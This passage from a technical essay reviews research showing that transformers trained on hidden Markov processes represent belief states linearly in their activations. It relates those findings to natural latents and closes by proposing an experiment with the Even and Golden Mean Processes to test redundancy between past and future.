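
Defenders of the hypothesis give two reasons to expect more overlap than this. The first, described by Chan and colleagues, is that little information travels far enough to matter to anyone, so most systems need to predict similar things. The second is that an agent in a complicated world can't know in advance which predictions it will need, so it has a reason to keep whatever might become relevant. Keeping all of that would bring the agent back towards the full causal state, including the cryptic part. Predictors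 would then be more likely to agree, but the information they agree on would be no more redundant.

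## What have trained neural networks been found to represent?

Researchers have trained neural networks on random processes whose causal states they can calculate, and have found those states in the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes internally for each input. A linear map can usually recover the states from the activations. However, these experiments don't test whether the future also determines a network's state, which must be true if the state is a natural latent. An experiment with the Even and Golden Mean Processes could test this.

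### Belief states and causal states

Most of these experiments use a hidden Markov model, which is a generator like the Simple Nonunifilar Source. An observer who knows the generator's rules but sees only its symbols can keep a belief state over the hidden states and update it with Bayes' rule after every symbol:

new belief in state j = Σ over i of [old belief in i × P(emit the symbol and move to j | i)] ÷ P(symbol | old belief)

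Two pasts that lead to the same belief give the same odds for the future, so they belong to the same causal state. The converse is also true, unless different beliefs give the same odds for every future.

An observer who has seen only a few symbols may hold beliefs that never occur again. Suppose a process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever:

| Symbols seen so far | Belief about the next position | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
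|---|---|---|
| None | All three positions equally likely | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 1/2 |
| 0, then 1 | Certainly the random bit | 1/2 |

Once the observer knows the position, they never return to the first two beliefs. The third recurs every three symbols, and recurrent beliefs correspond to the causal states. All three beliefs give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones.

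### The 2024 experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, forms belief states when trained only to predict the next symbol. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

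An observer's belief about which of three states a process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Researchers can calculate the whole pattern from the theory before training a network.

The transformer had four layers and read up to ten symbols. At each position it carried a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer read and added to. The researchers ran all possible inputs through the trained network and calculated the correct belief for each. They then used linear regression to predict the belief from the 64 numbers in the last layer. The predictions reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, which is a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale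 from 0 to 1.

Since a regression on 64 numbers can find patterns by accident, Shai and colleagues added several controls. They repeated the analysis at different points in training, and the fractal emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved. They fitted the map on a random 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was similar. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every input to the middle of the triangle.

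The Mess3 result can't show that the network represents anything beyond the odds for the next symbol. The generator's rules imply that:

P(next symbol is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in A's state)

The same formula holds for the other two symbols, so next-symbol probabilities and beliefs are linear functions of each other. A network that represented only the probabilities would therefore pass the same test.

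Shai and colleagues also trained a network on a process that outputs two fair random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the process's hidden state, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. No single layer of the trained network contained the full geometry of these beliefs, but a linear map from all the layers together recovered it. The distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-symbol odds explained only 31%.

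The refinement lemma doesn't guarantee this result for a transformer, because a transformer can use the whole context instead of carrying one state forward. The lemma also doesn't guarantee a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation that training produced is therefore an empirical finding.

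We can also apply the tests for natural latents to these two processes, although Shai and colleagues do not. In Mess3, every hidden state can lead to every other and emit every symbol, so no future rules out any past. Any redund is therefore constant, and the process has no exact natural latent over past and future. The process with the third bit has one. Its five-state epsilon-machine is co-unifilar, so its crypticity is zero and C and E are both 2.252 bits. The transformers represented beliefs in both cases, so finding a belief state in a network is not evidence that the state is a natural latent.

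### How attention constrains the belief update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention layer processes all positions at once. At each position it adds up contributions from the current and earlier symbols, with weights that can't be negative. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how such a sum could approximate a belief about the hidden state. The approximation starts from the long-run probability of each hidden state, then adds the change that each symbol would make to those probabilities if it were the only one seen.

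An old symbol's contribution has to fade at the same rate as the influence of the generator's old state on its current one. The generator moves to each of the other two states with probability x and stays where it is with probability 1 − 2x, so the old state's advantage in probability over either alternative is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. In the single-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues trained on Mess3, the attention weight on a symbol n steps back was close to proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ.

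When x is greater than 1/3, this factor is negative. At x = 1/2, for example, the generator never stays in the same state, so a symbol one step back is evidence against the state it is associated with, and a symbol two steps back is evidence for it. A single attention head can't give contributions of alternating sign. Networks with one head predicted worse and learned the wrong geometry. With two heads, one supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones, and the network matched the theory.

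The sum is still not the true belief, because it treats each symbol's evidence separately. The activations just after attention formed a different fractal, which the MLP that follows transformed into the belief geometry. The MLP processes each position separately, so everything the final representation contains about earlier symbols must already be present after attention, in a different shape. A researcher who looked only for the belief geometry at that point could wrongly conclude that the network had not yet computed the beliefs.

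Piotrowski and colleagues studied only small networks and one family of processes. Their predicted geometry is most accurate when a state emits its own symbol between 20% and 60% of the time. They could not explain why the representations of the first two symbols point in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

### Do networks split a joint state into parts?

When several independent processes run at once, a predictor could keep either one belief about every combination of their states or a separate belief about each process. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five small processes into single symbols from a set of 432. Nothing in a symbol showed that it came from five sources. A joint belief over all 3⁵ combinations of states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need two each, or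 ten in total.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. The theory predicts 10 if the network represents the five beliefs separately and 135 if it represents them as one joint belief. The main network was too small to hold the joint belief, but a network with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The five beliefs also occupied nearly perpendicular directions.

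The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. A false symbol misleads an observer about all five processes at once, so the observer's beliefs about them become linked, and keeping a separate belief about each process loses that link. At every noise level, the networks first compressed their representations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this made their predictions worse. They later added dimensions, and added more when there was more noise.

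Some of this preference may come from the network's output layer. A transformer's final activations determine the log probabilities of the symbols through a linear map. Without noise, the probability of a combined symbol is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, and these sums vary in at most 12 dimensions. A network that separates the sources already has the information this layer uses. As in Mess3, each source's belief also corresponds one to one with the odds for its next output, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two the network represents.

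The result is relevant to Chan and colleagues' objection that nothing in the mathematics favours temperature over a mixture of temperature and rotation. If networks tend to separate independent sources, two networks trained on the same data should at least divide their states into the same parts. But the parts need not be natural latents, because three of the five sources were versions of Mess3, which has no natural latent over its past and future.

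Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the experiment to two agents that respond to each other's outputs. They proved that an observer's beliefs about the two agents stay separate if they start separate. If each agent has three hidden states and the second can output three symbols, separate beliefs need 10 dimensions and a joint belief needs 26. A linear map recovered both beliefs from a trained transformer with an R² of at least 0.992.

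The researchers also tested whether the network uses these beliefs by replacing the part of its activations that represented one agent with the value for a different history. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's predictions and the correct ones for the substituted belief, although the method didn't work well for every process they tried.

Two of their other results limit what we can conclude from the parts. They proved that any process with two observed sequences can be described as two agents in feedback, so such a description doesn't show that the agents are real parts of the world. They also found that coarse-graining the observed symbols can destroy the separation and force a network to use more dimensions, so the parts a network finds depend on what someone chose to record.

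### Representations with fewer dimensions

Some processes need infinitely many hidden states in any classical model but can be generated with a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained ordinary networks on one such process. The correct beliefs lie in a disk, and a linear map from the networks' activations recovered that disk. They also used a process that no finite quantum system can generate but a more general theory can describe in three dimensions.

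They then compared the similarity of each pair of beliefs in theory with that pair's similarity in the network. The minimal descriptions gave an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. For the quantum and post-quantum processes, classical models that use only the last three symbols gave 0.36 to 0.56.

These networks run on classical computers and don't violate Shalizi and Crutchfield's proof that an optimal predictor must store at least C bits. They represent the causal states in few dimensions, but this doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to distinguish them. A disk, for example, has only two dimensions but contains infinitely many points. Points that give different odds for the future are different causal states, and an optimal predictor must tell all of them apart.

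### Do different networks learn the same representation?

The platonic representation hypothesis predicts that different networks will come to represent the world in the same way. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on the same processes as three kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state. All four learned essentially the same belief geometry, which was absent from randomly initialized networks. The researchers conclude that this supports and refines the hypothesis.

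Their measure compares each network with the theoretical geometry, so two networks can both score highly and still differ in everything the linear map ignores. This happened to some extent in the 2026 experiment with five sources, where recurrent networks also represented all five beliefs, but the activations of the larger ones settled less clearly into ten dimensions. Good predictors of the same process should agree about the beliefs, but the theory of optimal prediction does not guarantee that their representations will agree up to a linear map.

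In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested networks that had not trained on the processes. They gave six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models' predictions improved over roughly the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. A linear map fitted to later positions recovered the correct beliefs, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process.

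Several controls limit what this result shows. Sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before, or on nothing, also gave surprisingly high R² values in three of the four families of processes, so part of the fit doesn't reflect the full beliefs. In two families, the activations contained information about beliefs that next-letter odds could not explain. The evidence was mixed in a third, and in the fourth, Mess3, no linear map can separate beliefs from next-letter odds. The largest Qwen model typically predicted only as well as a model that uses the last three to five letters, and the smallest Gemma model sometimes did no better than one that uses only the last letter.

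Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the last ten positions with a different one. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, and their accuracy approached that of the unmodified model. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. They could not determine whether later predictions depend on the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next letter. This matters here because a causal state includes that part.

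Shai and Riechers co-wrote all of these studies except the one by Ehrlich and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2026 study of five sources. Replication by unconnected groups would make the findings more secure.

### An experiment that would test redundancy

Each of these experiments compares a network's activations with a belief calculated from the past. A good match is evidence that the activations contain the information needed to predict the future, as the mediation condition requires. Testing redundancy over past and future means checking whether someone who has seen only the future could work out the network's state.

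The Even and Golden Mean Processes with fair coin flips are a good pair for this, because they differ in crypticity but match in statistical complexity, entropy rate and the overall frequency of 1s. The experiment would have four steps:

1. For each process, train several networks to predict the next symbol and several others to predict the previous symbol from the sequence in reverse.
2. Check that every network's loss is close to the minimum of 0.667 bits per symbol. A network that remembers nothing loses 0.918 bits.
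3. Cut new sequences in the middle, with at least 20 symbols on each side. Give the forward networks only the symbols before the cut and the backward networks only those after it.
4. Train a translator to predict the causal state represented in one forward network from the activations of a backward network, then test it on sequences it has not seen. As a control, train another translator between two forward networks.

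For ideal networks, the theory predicts these results:

| Translation | Even Process | Golden Mean Process |
|---|---|---|
| Forward to forward | 0 bits uncertain, R² = 1 | 0 bits uncertain, R² = 1 |
| Backward to forward | 0 bits uncertain, R² = 1 | 0.667 bits uncertain, R² = 0.25 |

The control shows whether a failure in the second row comes from a weak translator. The target should be the causal state rather than all of a network's activations, because extra information, such as a copy of older symbols, could make translation fail for both processes. Accuracy alone would miss the 0.252 bits that the two sides share in the Golden Mean Process, because the best guess about the state from the future is right two thirds of the time, the same as always guessing state A.

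No translator can get below 0.667 bits for the Golden Mean Process, so a lower figure would mean that the two networks had seen some of the same symbols. If a linear translator fails on the Even Process but a more flexible one succeeds, the natural latent is present in a form that a linear translator can't read. If both fail even though the backward network predicts well, either the translators are too weak or the backward network computes the parity only in its later steps, without storing it where the researchers looked.

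Each process has the same statistics forward and in reverse, so its forward and backward networks could learn identical geometries. A similarity measure that compared only the shapes of their representations would give both processes a perfect score. But the networks for the Golden Mean Process still could not recover each other's states at a particular cut. Tests of convergence therefore need to compare representations of the same event from different sides, as well as representations of the same input.

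A variation could test whether a memory limit pushes a network towards natural latents. It would run the two processes side by side, give one network both pasts, and add noise to the network's internal state to limit how many bits it can carry from past to future. If the network has to predict only the next symbol of each sequence, remembering the state of either process is equally useful, because in both processes state A makes the next symbol a fair coin flip and state B makes it a certain 1. If it has to predict the next 20 symbols, and one bit of prediction is worth between about 1 and 2.71 bits of storage, the best summary under the information bottleneck keeps the parity of the Even Process and discards the last symbol of the Golden Mean Process. A network that kept both equally, or dropped the parity first, would be evidence against the claim that limited memory leads trained systems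 to natural latents.
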